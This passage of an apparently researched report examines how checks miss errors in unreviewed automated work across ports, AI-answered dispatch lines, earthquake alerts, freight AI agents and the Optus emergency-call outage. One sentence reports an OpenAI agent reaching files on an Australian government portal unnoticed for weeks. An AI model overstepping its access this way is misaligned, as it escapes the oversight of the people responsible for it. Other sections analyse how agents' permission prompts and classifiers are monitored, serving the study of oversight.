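Some checks catch errors without a person. Under ISO 6346, a container number has ten characters followed by a check digit. The check digit is the remainder when a weighted sum of the characters' values is divided by 11, with a remainder of 10 written as 0. If a gate camera misreads one digit of the serial number, the check digit almost always fails to match, and the software can refer the number to a clerk. If the camera misreads two, the wrong number passes about one time in ten. The terminal can catch most of those errors by comparing the number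 with its list of expected containers.

No such calculation can show whether a shipper has declared the contents truthfully. A container of oxidiser declared as furniture can have a correct number, a valid booking and consistent documents. The gate opens, the yard software treats the container as harmless, and the crane puts it wherever there is room. Each program works as designed on false information, and none raises an exception. A thief with a valid release code would get through the gate in much the same way.

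### Finding misdeclared cargo

A port can find a false declaration only by using information that didn't come from the shipper. Radiation detectors, for example, can reveal a radioactive source even if the manifest doesn't list one. But they can't detect oxidiser, and X-ray images may not distinguish it from other dense cargo, so officers may have to open the container and test what is inside.

Coast Guard staff at CBP's National Targeting Center told GAO that they often find containers that don't appear on any manifest, and that they alert the port because they don't know the contents. These alerts depend on a mismatch between the ship and its manifest, so a manifest that is complete but false would not prompt one.

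Dangerous-goods reviews have a related bias. The duty officer at the imagined terminal reviews containers whose shippers have declared ammonium nitrate or a similar substance. She may find poor packing or an expired permit, but her queue never includes containers whose shippers hid the dangerous cargo.

Opening every ordinary container would cost too much. In a hypothetical case, one ordinary container in 2,000 hides dangerous goods, and one in 1,000 of those causes a $50 million fire. The expected loss is $25 per container. If opening and checking a container costs $500, the terminal should do so only when the container is at least 20 times as risky as average. A risk score based on the shipper, the route and the wording of the booking might identify some of these high-risk containers.

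The terminal would still have to open some low-scored containers at random to find out whether the score worked. If one in 2,000 of them held hidden cargo, a sample of 500 would include none of those about 78% of the time, so a single port would need years of samples to estimate the rate. Ports and shipping lines could estimate it sooner by pooling their results, as long as they also recorded every container that matched its declaration.

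## Evidence from emergency response

A port can still open a container hours after software has ranked it as harmless. Emergency services have less time to correct a mistake, but they can sometimes count their mistakes more easily, because deaths and earthquakes enter official records even if no one recognised them at first. Mistakes are harder to count when an AI voice system answers a call and closes it without sending anyone.

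### A call to the non-emergency line

TechRadar's *AI is coming to 911 dispatch centers* describes how an AI voice system from the vendor Aurelian handles a non-emergency call, such as a complaint about loud music. The system introduces itself as an automated assistant, asks why the person is calling, asks follow-up questions, completes a report and sends it to the right department. No dispatcher has to speak to the caller, although someone may read the report later. The system handles petty theft and questions about snow removal in a similar way. In Volusia County, Florida, an assistant named Ava also takes calls about potholes and minor traffic problems, according to Police1's *Fla. sheriff's office cuts down dispatcher OT by automating non-emergency calls*.

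If a caller says that a woman next door is screaming for help, the system should transfer him to a dispatcher. Prepared's *How AI voice assistants help 911 centers triage non-emergency calls*, a vendor's guide, calls for a transfer when a call becomes "urgent or ambiguous". Gadget Review's *AI Is Already Answering Your 911 Calls for Help*, from a consumer-technology site, lists chest pain, violence and immediate danger as triggers. Those cases are easy, but a caller who says his father is "acting strange" could be describing a drunk man or a stroke, and a list of alarming words wouldn't distinguish the two.

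Local agencies give automated call systems different permissions. Police1's *How AI is helping a Nevada police department reduce non-emergency dispatch calls* describes an assistant in Sparks that answers every call to the non-emergency number. It answers questions when it can, passes other callers to the right person and sends potentially life-threatening calls to a 911 dispatcher. Figueroa (2026), in *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*, reports that San Diego County's system categorises each call before transferring it to a dispatcher or an outside agency. Fairfax County (2025) limited a test in Virginia to calls that needed no police, fire or ambulance response. That limit can apply only once the caller's need is known, so its safety depends on the first few questions.

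New Orleans plans to use AI on its 911 line to identify calls about known incidents. After a big crash, dozens of people may call about it. Orleans Parish Communication District's *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (2026) describes an AI agent that asks these callers whether they are calling about the known incident. Those who say yes can get information or updates, and those who say no go to a person. The district says the AI will not handle emergency calls. But if the agent asked nothing else, a driver trapped in a second car could truthfully answer yes and get an update instead of help.

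### What the published figures count

Most published figures are for calls that dispatchers no longer have to take. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, reports that AI tools cut non-emergency call volume by up to 40% at Jeffcom 911 in Colorado and by 36% on average in Monterey County, California. San Diego officials say their system diverted nearly 20% of non-emergency traffic from dispatchers soon after its launch in March 2026 (Government Technology, *San Diego Sheriff Taps AI for Non-Emergency Calls*, 2026). *Amazon AI helps Virginia 911 call center prioritize calls* (WTVR, 2025) cites county figures showing that Arlington County, Virginia, had nearly 16,000 fewer non-emergency calls in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Other changes between the two years may have contributed to that drop.

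Aurelian claims a much higher figure, about three-quarters of non-emergency calls in the areas it serves. This is the vendor's own number, and Aurelian may count as "handled" some calls that San Diego would not count as "diverted". If all the remaining calls went to people, the transfer rate would be about 25%.

None of these figures measures how many emergencies the systems missed. A voice system that mistakenly closed every emergency call would reduce dispatchers' workload more than one that transferred those calls. Vendors or dispatch centres may have checked privately, but there appears to be no published count of emergencies among the calls that AI closed without a transfer.

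Even a small share of missed emergencies could matter. The Willamette Valley Communications Center in Oregon, which is testing an assistant on its non-emergency lines, takes around 500,000 emergency and non-emergency calls a year for 32 agencies, according to Norcross (2026) in *Have a non-emergency?*. Suppose a voice system at a similar centre closed 50,000 calls a year, and one in 1,000 concealed an emergency. Fifty people a year would need urgent help and not get it from that call. If a supervisor listened to a random sample of 1,000 closed calls, she would find one such case on average, with a 37% chance of finding none.

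The centre could also compare closed calls with 911 calls from the same number over the next day. This would find a son who rang back when his father collapsed, but would miss one who drove his father to hospital. Staff could also place seeded calls, describing scripted emergencies in vague words, and record how many the system transferred, although the result would depend on how closely the scripts resembled real callers. All these checks cover only calls that connected, so they would miss those that failed in the Optus outage in Australia.

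### Which calls get a second listen

Dispatch centres reviewed their own work long before they had AI. In a typical quality review, a supervisor listens to a recording of a finished call and scores how the dispatcher handled it. Until recently, only people did these reviews.

Call review was also patchy. Urgent Communications' *Need for PSAP quality-assurance processes will rise with next-generation 911* reports an old survey of participants in a webinar for North American dispatch centres. Between 40% and 50% had no formal review programme. Of those with one, only about 11% used an automated process to pick calls at random, while about 32% picked them by hand. Supervisors who pick by hand may favour short calls or calls they already suspect had problems.

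The professional bodies APCO International and the National Emergency Number Association (NENA) publish the main American standard. The current edition, 1.107.2-2025, received final approval on 24 October 2025. APCO International's *APCO Announces the Final Approval and Publication of Quality Assurance* (2025) lists new guidance on AI and automation, improved protocols for severe and catastrophic events, and stronger processes for keeping evaluators' scores consistent. The standard's components are recommendations, so a centre must follow them only if a state or an employer requires it.

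People associate the standard with a 2% sampling rule, and Pennsylvania has made that figure binding in rules that align with the 2015 edition. The Pennsylvania Emergency Management Agency's *911 Training, Certification, and Quality Assurance/Quality Improvement Requirements* (2026) requires each centre to review at least 2% of its emergency calls and to include randomly selected events in its programme. A centre can ask for a lower rate if its call volume makes 2% too burdensome. Dispatchers must get the results within 30 days of the event.

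Each Pennsylvania centre must define "catastrophic" incident types that trigger an automatic review after the event. This escalation threshold works only if the record shows the right type. If a dispatcher or an AI system files a stabbing as a noise complaint, the record won't trigger a review until someone connects it with the victim.

The 2% rule has a similar gap. Each centre decides what counts as an emergency call, and every other call is a non-emergency. If AI wrongly closes a call as routine, that call therefore drops out of the group that reviewers must sample. The rules also define a case review as an assessment of a telecommunicator, meaning a person the centre employs. AI tools that assist with reviews must meet the same requirements as human reviewers, but that provision does not cover AI that answers calls.

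The Ohio Administrative Code's rule *Quality Assurance (QA)/Quality Improvement (QI)* (2026) covers calls in which a dispatcher gave, or should have given, medical instructions before the ambulance arrived. To find omissions, a reviewer has to look through calls in which nobody gave instructions. Centres must report how many medical incidents they had, how many calls they reviewed and how many included instructions, but they needn't report how many of the reviewed calls went wrong.

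The California Highway Patrol's *HPM 60.1* sets a monthly review of at least five randomly chosen calls per dispatcher, not all of them 911 calls. Buono (2026) reports in *Long Beach to use new AI program to review 911 dispatch calls* that Long Beach, also in California, is moving to software that scores every call. The last column of the table is inferred from each rule or programme.

| Where | What gets reviewed | Would this reach a call that AI closed as a non-emergency? |
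|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | At least 2% of emergency calls, plus catastrophic events | Only if the centre chose to include it |
| Ohio | At least 2% of calls that involved or needed medical instructions | Only if someone realised that the caller needed instructions |
| California Highway Patrol | At least five random calls per dispatcher | Probably not, because no dispatcher took the call |
| Long Beach | Every 911 call by software, and flagged calls by supervisors | Probably not, because the software rates dispatchers |

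### When software scores every call

Supervisors in Long Beach used to review 2% of calls by hand, or 12,000 of the roughly 600,000 received each year. CommsCoach AI, a program from GovWorx, will instead score every call on professionalism, tone, follow-up questions and judgement, and supervisors will review the ones it flags. The contract costs $68,000 a year, or about 11 cents a call. The programme was still in a pilot phase in February 2026. GovWorx says around 250 other centres use its software, and RapidSOS, another vendor, introduced scoring of every call in 2026.

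Such a tool could find far more errors than a random sample. Suppose dispatchers make a serious mistake in one call in 1,000, or 600 a year in Long Beach, and the software flags 12,000 calls that include 70% of those mistakes. Supervisors who reviewed the flagged calls would hear 420 mistakes, compared with about 12 in a random sample of the same size.

Supervisors would not hear the other 180. If they stopped drawing random calls, the city could also no longer estimate that number. They could use 2,000 of their 12,000 reviews on calls the software hadn't flagged, though they would probably then miss some of the 420. Even if that sample contained no mistakes, there could still be nearly 900 unflagged bad calls a year, by the same calculation that applies to the terminal's slot changes. This check is weak, but it would detect a scoring program that had stopped working.

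People check only some of the scores, mainly the low ones. A dispatcher with an unfairly low score can expect a supervisor to listen, but an undeservedly high score attracts no attention. Eventide Communications says its similar tool does not replace qualified evaluators or human oversight. Vendors don't seem to publish how often those evaluators disagree with the software, though this would be useful to know.

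IAED Journal's *AI-Based Quality Assurance* argues that AI can review dispatch calls properly only if it has specific standards to work from, not guidelines that dispatchers may ignore. The argument is reasonable, although the journal has an interest in it because it belongs to an academy that maintains dispatch protocols. However, a dispatcher can follow a protocol politely and completely while the caller leaves out the one fact that mattered. Software that scores the transcript has no more information than the dispatcher had, so it may give that call full marks.

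### Urgent patients in low-priority categories

Medical researchers avoid this problem by comparing the dispatch decision with what happened to the patient. Under-triage means placing an urgent patient in a low-priority category. In the two studies below, people made the decisions using written or computerised protocols, not AI.

Feldman, Verbeek and colleagues (2006), in *Comparison of the Medical Priority Dispatch System to an Out-of-hospital Patient Acuity Score*, compared dispatch priorities in Toronto with paramedics' assessments of the same patients. Dispatchers gave a high priority to about 68% of the patients whom paramedics judged to be seriously ill or injured, so they under-triaged roughly a third. They also gave a high priority to about a third of the less urgent patients.

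In *Preventable deaths following emergency medical dispatch*, Andersen, Johnsen and colleagues (2014) linked 18 months of emergency calls in three Danish regions to national registries. The dispatch centres had not sent an ambulance with lights and sirens to 94,488 callers, of whom 152 (0.16%) died the same day. After listening to the calls and reading the patients' charts, a panel of outside doctors judged 18 of the deaths potentially preventable and none definitely preventable. In 13 of the 18 cases, staff had not used the dispatch protocol or had used it incorrectly.

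The Toronto study's error rate of about 32% is a share of urgent patients, while the Danish study's death rate of 0.16% is a share of low-priority callers, most of whom were never in danger, so the two figures don't conflict. Most urgent patients also survive even if the ambulance is slower. A centre could therefore under-triage a third of its urgent patients and still see very few deaths among the people it ranked low, so a low death rate alone is poor evidence of accurate triage.

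Because the audit selected cases by outcome, it also found some that a random audit would probably have missed. A random 2% sample of the Danish callers would have had only about a 30% chance of including any of the 18 potentially preventable deaths. However, the outcome-based audit left out people who died the next day or survived with lasting damage.

Both methods become harder to use when AI closes the call. Paramedics can assess only the patients they visit, and they don't visit a caller who was given information about snow removal. Danish researchers can link a call to a death because residents have a national identification number. A non-emergency line in the United States may record little more than a phone number, which might belong to the patient's neighbour. To audit its voice system, a centre would therefore have to arrange the link beforehand, perhaps by matching addresses with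 ambulance and hospital records.

### Earthquake alerts without approval

A dispatcher can take over a call that an AI system has begun, but earthquake early warning leaves no time for a person to intervene. ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates for the West Coast, runs algorithms that scientists designed for this one task and is not an AI agent.

When several seismometers pick up the first waves of an earthquake, the software estimates its location and magnitude and predicts how strongly the ground will shake in each area. Public alerts have a magnitude threshold, which screens out small earthquakes, and an intensity threshold, which excludes places too far away to feel much. The government's Wireless Emergency Alerts go to phones when the estimated magnitude is at least 5.0 and the predicted intensity is at least IV (light shaking) on the Modified Mercalli scale. The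 MyShake phone app uses lower thresholds of magnitude 4.5 and intensity III (weak shaking).

Organisations that connect ShakeAlert to trains, water valves or other equipment choose their own thresholds for automatic action, based on what the equipment does. BART, the railway in the San Francisco Bay Area, uses the system to slow its trains.

Each operator has to decide in advance how sure the software must be before the equipment acts. Let *C* be the cost of acting on a false alert and *B* the loss that acting on a true one prevents. Acting is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is true is above

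*C* / (*B* + *C*)

If slowing trains for a false alarm costs a railway $2,000 in delays, and slowing them before real shaking prevents $500,000 of loss on average, the railway should slow its trains whenever the chance of real shaking is above 0.4%. A factory that would lose a $100,000 batch by stopping for a false alarm, and would save the same $500,000 by stopping before real shaking, should stop only when the chance is above about 17%. The harm from a false phone alert is harder to express in dollars, because it may mainly be that people ignore the next alert.

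### The false alert in Nevada

At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. Phones in the San Francisco Bay Area, some 180 miles away, received instructions to drop, cover and hold on, according to a Reuters report in Aletihad. A USGS geophysicist told Reuters that earlier errors had exaggerated an earthquake's size or depth, but that he knew of no previous false alert like this one.

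USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), published on 13 January, gives a preliminary explanation. The software had interpreted data from five seismometers as an earthquake. Three produced false readings because communications between Reno and the data-processing centres malfunctioned. A fourth was faulty, and the fifth, in a town or city, had picked up local noise. ShakeAlert has safeguards against such signals, but they were insufficient.

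Instead of getting a second opinion, the software requires several stations to agree. This works well if the stations fail independently. If each of three stations had a one-in-1,000 chance of a false reading at a given moment, all three would fail together one time in a billion. But if they all depend on one communications link with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail together is also one in 1,000. The Nevada alert was partly a common-cause error of this kind.

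Moderately higher thresholds would not have blocked the alert, because the false magnitude was well above all the public thresholds. A threshold of 6.0 would have blocked it, but would also have blocked warnings of real earthquakes strong enough to damage buildings.

A seismologist given a minute to review the alert might have noticed that other nearby stations were quiet. But strong shaking travels roughly 200 kilometres in a minute, so in a real earthquake the people who most needed the warning would have felt the ground move before she approved it. Human review could only come after the alert was sent. Fang (2025), in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*, reports that the agency cancelled the alert several minutes later, while FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* puts the delay at roughly an hour. By then, people had already taken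 cover or ignored the message.

The slower review was more useful because it pointed to a different repair. On the first day, officials said at least four stations had detected ground motion, according to KQED, but the January account traced most of the false readings to communications and equipment. By then, California lawmakers had demanded an explanation (Graff, 2025, *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*). USGS says it is changing how the software recognises false triggers while keeping detection extremely fast. These aims conflict, because waiting for more stations makes an alert more reliable but delays it.

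Testing beforehand takes the place of human approval. *Earthquake Early Warning ShakeAlert System* (Cochran, Kohler and colleagues, 2018) describes a platform that tests new software versions on recordings of past earthquakes and on live data before they can issue alerts. Engineers can now add the signals from December 2025 to the recordings and check whether a revised version would repeat the mistake and whether it would still detect real earthquakes in time.

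Seismologists catalogue earthquakes whether or not ShakeAlert issued a warning, so reviewers can count its misses as well as its false alarms. Dispatch centres lack this advantage, but a centre could copy part of the method by running its voice system on old calls whose outcomes it knows. The test would be less exact, since the system may ask a question that the original dispatcher never asked, and someone would have to guess the caller's answer.

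## Evidence from logistics and from AI agents in daily use

Freight companies have no equivalent of the earthquake catalogue, so they have to look for misread orders and wrongly classified parcels themselves. Two large American firms, the parcel carrier UPS and the freight broker C.H. Robinson, have described how much work their AI completes without a person, though their figures mostly cover speed and volume.

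### Customs entries at UPS

After the $800 exemption ended in August 2025, far more parcels needed a full customs entry, and UPS prepares many of those entries itself. According to the company's *Earnings call transcript* (2025), 13,000 packages a day needed clearance for duty in March 2025, and UPS cleared about 21% of them without manual intervention. In September, it cleared 90% of 112,000 packages a day without manual intervention.

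The number of packages staff handled therefore rose only slightly, from about 10,300 a day to 11,200, while the number that cleared without them rose from about 2,700 to 100,800. At March's rate of automation, staff would have had to handle about 88,000 packages a day in September.

The software may have improved less than the jump from 21% to 90% suggests. Many of the new entries were presumably for cheap consumer goods that used to enter duty-free, and these may be easier to classify than the goods that were already subject to duty.

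Some packages went to staff for review because information was missing. People who normally used foreign postal services turned to UPS, and many didn't supply the details customs required. Staff called them, sometimes repeatedly, often about food they were sending to relatives.

A check for missing information won't catch false information, such as a seller declaring a $300 jacket as a $30 shirt. UPS also uses AI to apply the right product codes and tariff rules, according to Supply Chain Dive. PYMNTS's *UPS Automates 90% of Daily Customs Clearances With AI Agents* describes classification, documentation and error checking as one continuous process. If the step that checks a product code relies on the same model or data as the step that chose it, both could make the same mistake.

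UPS also reports that 97% of its shipments clear customs on the first day. That figure measures speed, and a package with the wrong tariff code can clear just as quickly. The phrase "without any manual intervention" leaves open whether anyone checks a sample of entries later. Even if UPS checked a random 300 of a day's unattended entries and found no errors, about 1,000 of that day's entries could still be wrong.

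### Quotes, orders and missed pickups at C.H. Robinson

C.H. Robinson arranges shipments for customers and hires other companies to carry them. Its North American trucking division receives about 600,000 requests for price quotes a year. In FreightWaves' *How is C.H. Robinson using AI?*, its chief financial officer, Damon Lee, says staff could answer only 60% to 65% of them and took 17 to 20 minutes to answer each one. An AI agent now answers every request, each in 32 seconds. Fortune (2026) reports similar figures from the chief executive. For about a third of requests, the agent did not replace a human decision, because customers used to receive a late answer or none.

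According to a slide presentation by C.H. Robinson (2026), the account team sets a pricing strategy, the agent emails the quote, and the team gives feedback to improve later quotes. The company labels the feedback step "Human in the Loop", but the customer already has the price by then, so this is at most after-the-fact review. People influence the price beforehand through the strategy. But Lee says another agent tests that strategy within minutes and adjusts it hundreds of times a day, so the settings people chose in the morning may no longer apply in the afternoon.

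Quotes can go wrong even when the customer's request looks complete. C.H. Robinson explains that an agent quoting a sea shipment from Shanghai has to work out which of two ports the customer means, and that the 43 terminals there charge different fees.

The company's accounts would reveal some pricing errors but not others. If an agent quotes $1,500 for a load that costs $1,800 to move, the customer will probably accept, and the broker will see the loss. If it quotes $2,500, the customer goes elsewhere, and the lost sale looks like any other. This is the selective-labels problem again, because the customer's choice determines which errors the accounts reveal.

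Another agent reads emailed orders and enters them into the company's system. C.H. Robinson (2025) reported that it processes 5,500 truckload orders a day and saves 600 hours of labour, or about six and a half minutes an order. If staff spent two minutes checking each order, the checks would take 183 of those hours. Checking a random sample of 100 orders a day at the same rate would take a little over three hours.

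Agents also follow up on missed pickups in less-than-truckload shipping, where several customers' freight shares a truck. According to C.H. Robinson, software now performs 95% of these checks. One agent phones the carrier and another decides what to do next, while people handle exceptions. A wrong answer from the carrier may not count as an exception if it is clear. For example, a clerk might mistakenly say that a driver collected the freight yesterday when it is still on the dock.

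The table summarises these disclosures. The last column lists the companies' reported results, none of which is an error rate for unreviewed work.

| Work | Share done without a person | What sends a case to a person | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPS customs clearance | 90% of 112,000 packages a day | Missing information, perhaps among other things | 97% of shipments clear on the first day |
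| C.H. Robinson truck quotes | All of about 600,000 a year | Not stated | Reply in 32 seconds |
| C.H. Robinson less-than-truckload orders | Over 75% | Not stated | Automated share up from 50% |
| C.H. Robinson missed-pickup checks | 95% | Exceptions | 42% fewer unnecessary return trips |
| C.H. Robinson customs documents | Not stated | Brokers keep validation and compliance | 23% less time spent |

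The fall in return trips is the most informative result in the table, because it depends partly on whether the agents' decisions were right. But this measure leaves out freight that stayed behind because an agent wrongly treated it as already taken by a truck.

In a March analysis, C.H. Robinson (2026) also found that on-time pickups were 7% better when AI handled the orders and appointments. The company describes this as an association. If the AI tended to get simpler shipments, they might have been picked up on time anyway.

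C.H. Robinson seems more cautious than UPS about customs work. Its agents sort more than four dozen types of document, extract data and request anything missing, but licensed brokers still do the critical validation. This may be because a mistake on a full container usually costs more than a mistake on a parcel.

### Truck inspections and fraudulent carriers

Some officials want to remove prior approval from minor government work too. FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* reports remarks by Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the US Department of Transportation, at a conference in May 2026. His responsibilities include the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking companies and handles about 500,000 inspections a year. The agency believes many fraudulent carriers escape its checks. Saini discussed having AI agents request documents from carriers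 and take over other low-risk tasks. If people had to stay in the loop, he said, "your human will always be your limiting factor". The department was considering the change but had not adopted it as policy.

His argument is strongest for carriers that nobody checks now. An unnecessary request for documents might take an honest carrier an hour to answer, and an agent could write to thousands of firms that inspectors never reach. But having officials approve the requests need not take much labour. At one minute each, approving 500,000 requests a year would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly five full-time staff. Reading the replies and deciding what to do about them would take far longer, so automating those steps would save the most time, but mistakes there matter more.

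Requesting an insurance certificate is low-risk, but accepting one is not, because a fraudulent carrier can send a forgery and gain a clean record if the agent marks the file complete. Saini himself said that agents should take over only "benign decisions" and that the government has to be able to explain its decisions. Other officials were more reluctant, including Melody Bell of the Department of Energy, who said at the same event that people would always have a part in her organisation's work.

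Freight brokers also have to decide which carriers to trust. In its annual report, C.H. Robinson (2026) reports using a third-party service to confirm that each US trucking firm has a licence, insurance and federal authority, when the contract is signed and afterwards. The more than 450,000 carriers on its platform can book loads instantly.

Checks like these can show that a trucking firm is genuine, but not that the person booking a load works for it. A thief might get into a firm's registration, replace its phone number and email address, and book a truckload of televisions in its name. A broker who called the new number to confirm the booking would reach the thief. The change of phone number, the booking and the confirmation would each look routine.

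The cost rule can help a broker decide when to check a changed phone number. Suppose that calling the old number costs $10 and exposes 80% of frauds, and that a stolen load costs $150,000. Calling is then worthwhile if more than about one change in 12,000 is fraudulent. The broker has to call the old number because a thief may have supplied the new one. The broker could also suspend instant booking for a few days after any change to contact details, which would guard against the whole sequence and give the real carrier time to notice.

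### How people supervise AI agents in practice

Usage records from other kinds of work show how supervision changes as people get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. They come from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from its public API, which other firms use to build products on its models.

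By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval for everything. People with fewer than 50 sessions' experience did so in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

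Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but not every interruption means someone caught an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks.

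An uninterrupted turn is even harder to interpret, because the user may have watched every step or been away. Half of all turns took less than about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch easily. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, each a single use of another program by an agent, and had its own model, Claude, classify them. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

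The 73% figure could be too high or too low. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, it found that Claude had sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the company treats the figure as an upper bound. But a customer might review an agent's work later, in a system Anthropic can't observe. Involvement "in some way" doesn't necessarily mean that anyone approved the action. Human involvement also fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

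If 0.8% of the imagined terminal's 10,000 daily actions were irreversible, a person could easily review all 80. But Anthropic's method judged each call in isolation, so it could miss a harmful sequence of calls, such as a change of hazard class followed by a release.

Most of this evidence comes from software work, which accounted for nearly half of the API calls and almost all use of Claude Code. No other field accounted for more than a few per cent of the API calls. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but a duty officer can't test a dangerous-goods declaration that way. Anthropic acknowledges that people may be slower to move away from approving each step in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

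A few groups of calls resembled the work of ports and emergency services. One involved responses to fires, and another involved the movement of reactive chemicals in laboratories. Anthropic couldn't tell whether these were real operations or simulations.

Anthropic, which sells these agents, concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its data show what experienced users prefer, not how many errors they catch. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, highlights another Anthropic finding, that users approved 93% of permission prompts. This rate does not show how carefully they reviewed them either. If 93% of the proposed actions were right, careful reviewers who refused only the wrong ones would have the same approval rate as careless ones who refused 7% at random. Deliberately planted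 errors could distinguish the two groups, as they did in some of the experiments on reviewers.

Cursor, which makes another coding tool, has published figures for a system in which software does most of the reviewing. Lists of permitted commands and a sandbox cover most actions, and a classifier checks the rest. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and tells the agent why, so the agent can try something else and only some blocked actions reach the user. About 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. These are also a vendor's own figures, and they don't show how many harmful actions the classifier allowed.

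### What surveys can measure

Human review of an AI agent can cost more than running its model. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, cites McKinsey's figures for a bank's customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs, and the AI model's processing made up 20% to 25%. At those proportions, halving spending on oversight would cut the agent's variable costs by more than a third.

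That gives managers a strong reason to review fewer actions, but to apply the cost rule they would also need to know how much loss the reviews prevent. Pan similarly argues that the industry needs evidence on where human intervention catches serious problems and where it only adds delay. The proportions may also be very different at a port, where a review might concern a container of ammonium nitrate rather than a question about a bank card.

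Surveys of practice rely on companies' own reports. TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies planned to deploy AI agents within two years and 21% of respondents reported a mature model for governing them. A manager could honestly call a system mature because it has clear permissions, prompt approvals and complete logs, even if nobody has ever checked the actions it took without human review.

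The same article describes how some firms divide work between people and agents. At the technology company Cognizant, people sign off on agents' transactions according to legal, regulatory and ethical criteria, and the company gives agents more independence as its trust in them grows. Sometimes one agent decides that a person must review another agent's transaction. Dan Leiva, a consultant, would let agents route packages alone but have a person review any shipping return that an agent flags as an exception.

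Growing trust could mean that the agents rarely make mistakes or that their reviewers rarely notice the mistakes. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by surveying companies about how many unreviewed actions each one checked last month, how it chose them and how many were wrong.

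## Failures that began with actions classed as low-impact

Companies seldom publish error rates for work that nobody reviews, but when a failure is bad enough to be investigated, investigators can trace it to the action that started it. In Australia, a telecoms company's firewall change, rated "no impact", cut people off from emergency services. The security firm CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers with a routine data file. In Antwerp and Rotterdam, drug gangs collected containers using codes that the gate software accepted as normal. In the only one of these cases involving an AI agent, an OpenAI agent looking up statistics got into files on an Australian government portal, and nobody noticed for weeks.

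People investigated these actions because they went wrong, so the cases can't show how often minor actions fail. Nobody commissioned a report on the 15 earlier firewall upgrades in the same Optus programme, which were successful according to *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post on Surfing Complexity, a blog about how complex systems fail.

### A firewall change in South Australia

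On 18 September 2025, many customers of Optus, Australia's second-largest phone company, couldn't reach Triple Zero, the national emergency number, for almost 14 hours. The fault was in a human procedure and involved no AI. The Optus board commissioned a review from Kerry Schott and published it that December. TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications association, has published a detailed account of the review by the trade newsletter CommsDay.

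Optus had asked its contractor Nokia to upgrade a series of firewalls. Engineers sometimes isolate a firewall, or take it out of service, while they work on it. The firewall at the Regency Park exchange was of a type that doesn't normally need isolation, and nobody had isolated equipment in the programme's six previous upgrades of that type, but an Optus engineer chose to do so "to err on the side of caution". Isolation is safe only if engineers divert calls first, and the request to Nokia didn't clearly include this step. On 17 September, Nokia chose a written procedure from 2022 that left out the diversion, although a newer one had been in use at the same exchange weeks earlier.

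Nokia rated the job both urgent and "no impact", so it skipped a deeper engineering review. The senior Change Advisory Board didn't examine the job either, because the asset register listed the firewall as low-risk.

Shortly after midnight, engineers locked the gateway that carried the calls. Ordinary calls failed briefly and then found another gateway. Emergency calls behaved differently because each needed a new registration, and the phone had to work out whether to try another gateway, carrier or radio technology. Of 605 emergency call attempts, 150 connected. The rival carriers Telstra and TPG carried 66 of those, and the other 84 found another path within Optus. However, according to Optus's submission to a parliamentary inquiry, as reported in iTnews' *Optus fast-tracks network operations insourcing from Nokia*, all 605 were phone numbers whose calls did not succeed. Some of the numbers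 may have belonged to defibrillator boxes that dial automatically when someone opens them.

The first alert came within minutes, and Nokia assumed that the planned firewall work had set it off. After a second alert about half an hour later, Optus opened an incident and asked whether the work was the cause, but nobody investigated. The engineers also missed a rise in call failures that showed up in their checks after the work.

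Optus also monitored emergency calls only as a national total. The 455 failures over 14 hours averaged about 32 an hour. Suppose a national monitor normally counts 1,000 emergency calls an hour, give or take 60. A drop of 32 would be within the normal range. But the affected callers made about 43 attempts an hour and only about 11 got through, which a regional monitor would have made obvious. Telstra, which runs the service that answers Triple Zero calls, similarly missed a small increase in calls. It said that 66 extra calls spread over 14 hours and three regions were "not discernible", according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*.

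Between 10:13 a.m. and 2:11 p.m., five customers contacted Optus and correctly reported that they couldn't reach Triple Zero. Operators followed a script that focused on immediate danger and escalated none of the reports. A caller whose emergency had passed would presumably have seemed like an ordinary customer with a faulty phone. One asked for advice on buying a new handset. The script also set an escalation threshold, but the threshold depended on the danger to the caller and not on what the call revealed about the network.

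Optus tested emergency calls only after South Australia's ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 p.m. It declared a major incident at 1:51. At 2:20 it told Nokia to unlock the gateway, and service returned within minutes. Chisholm's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* reports that Optus told the federal communications department at 2:52 that it had resolved the matter and that the outage had affected up to 10 calls. More than 450 calls had actually failed.

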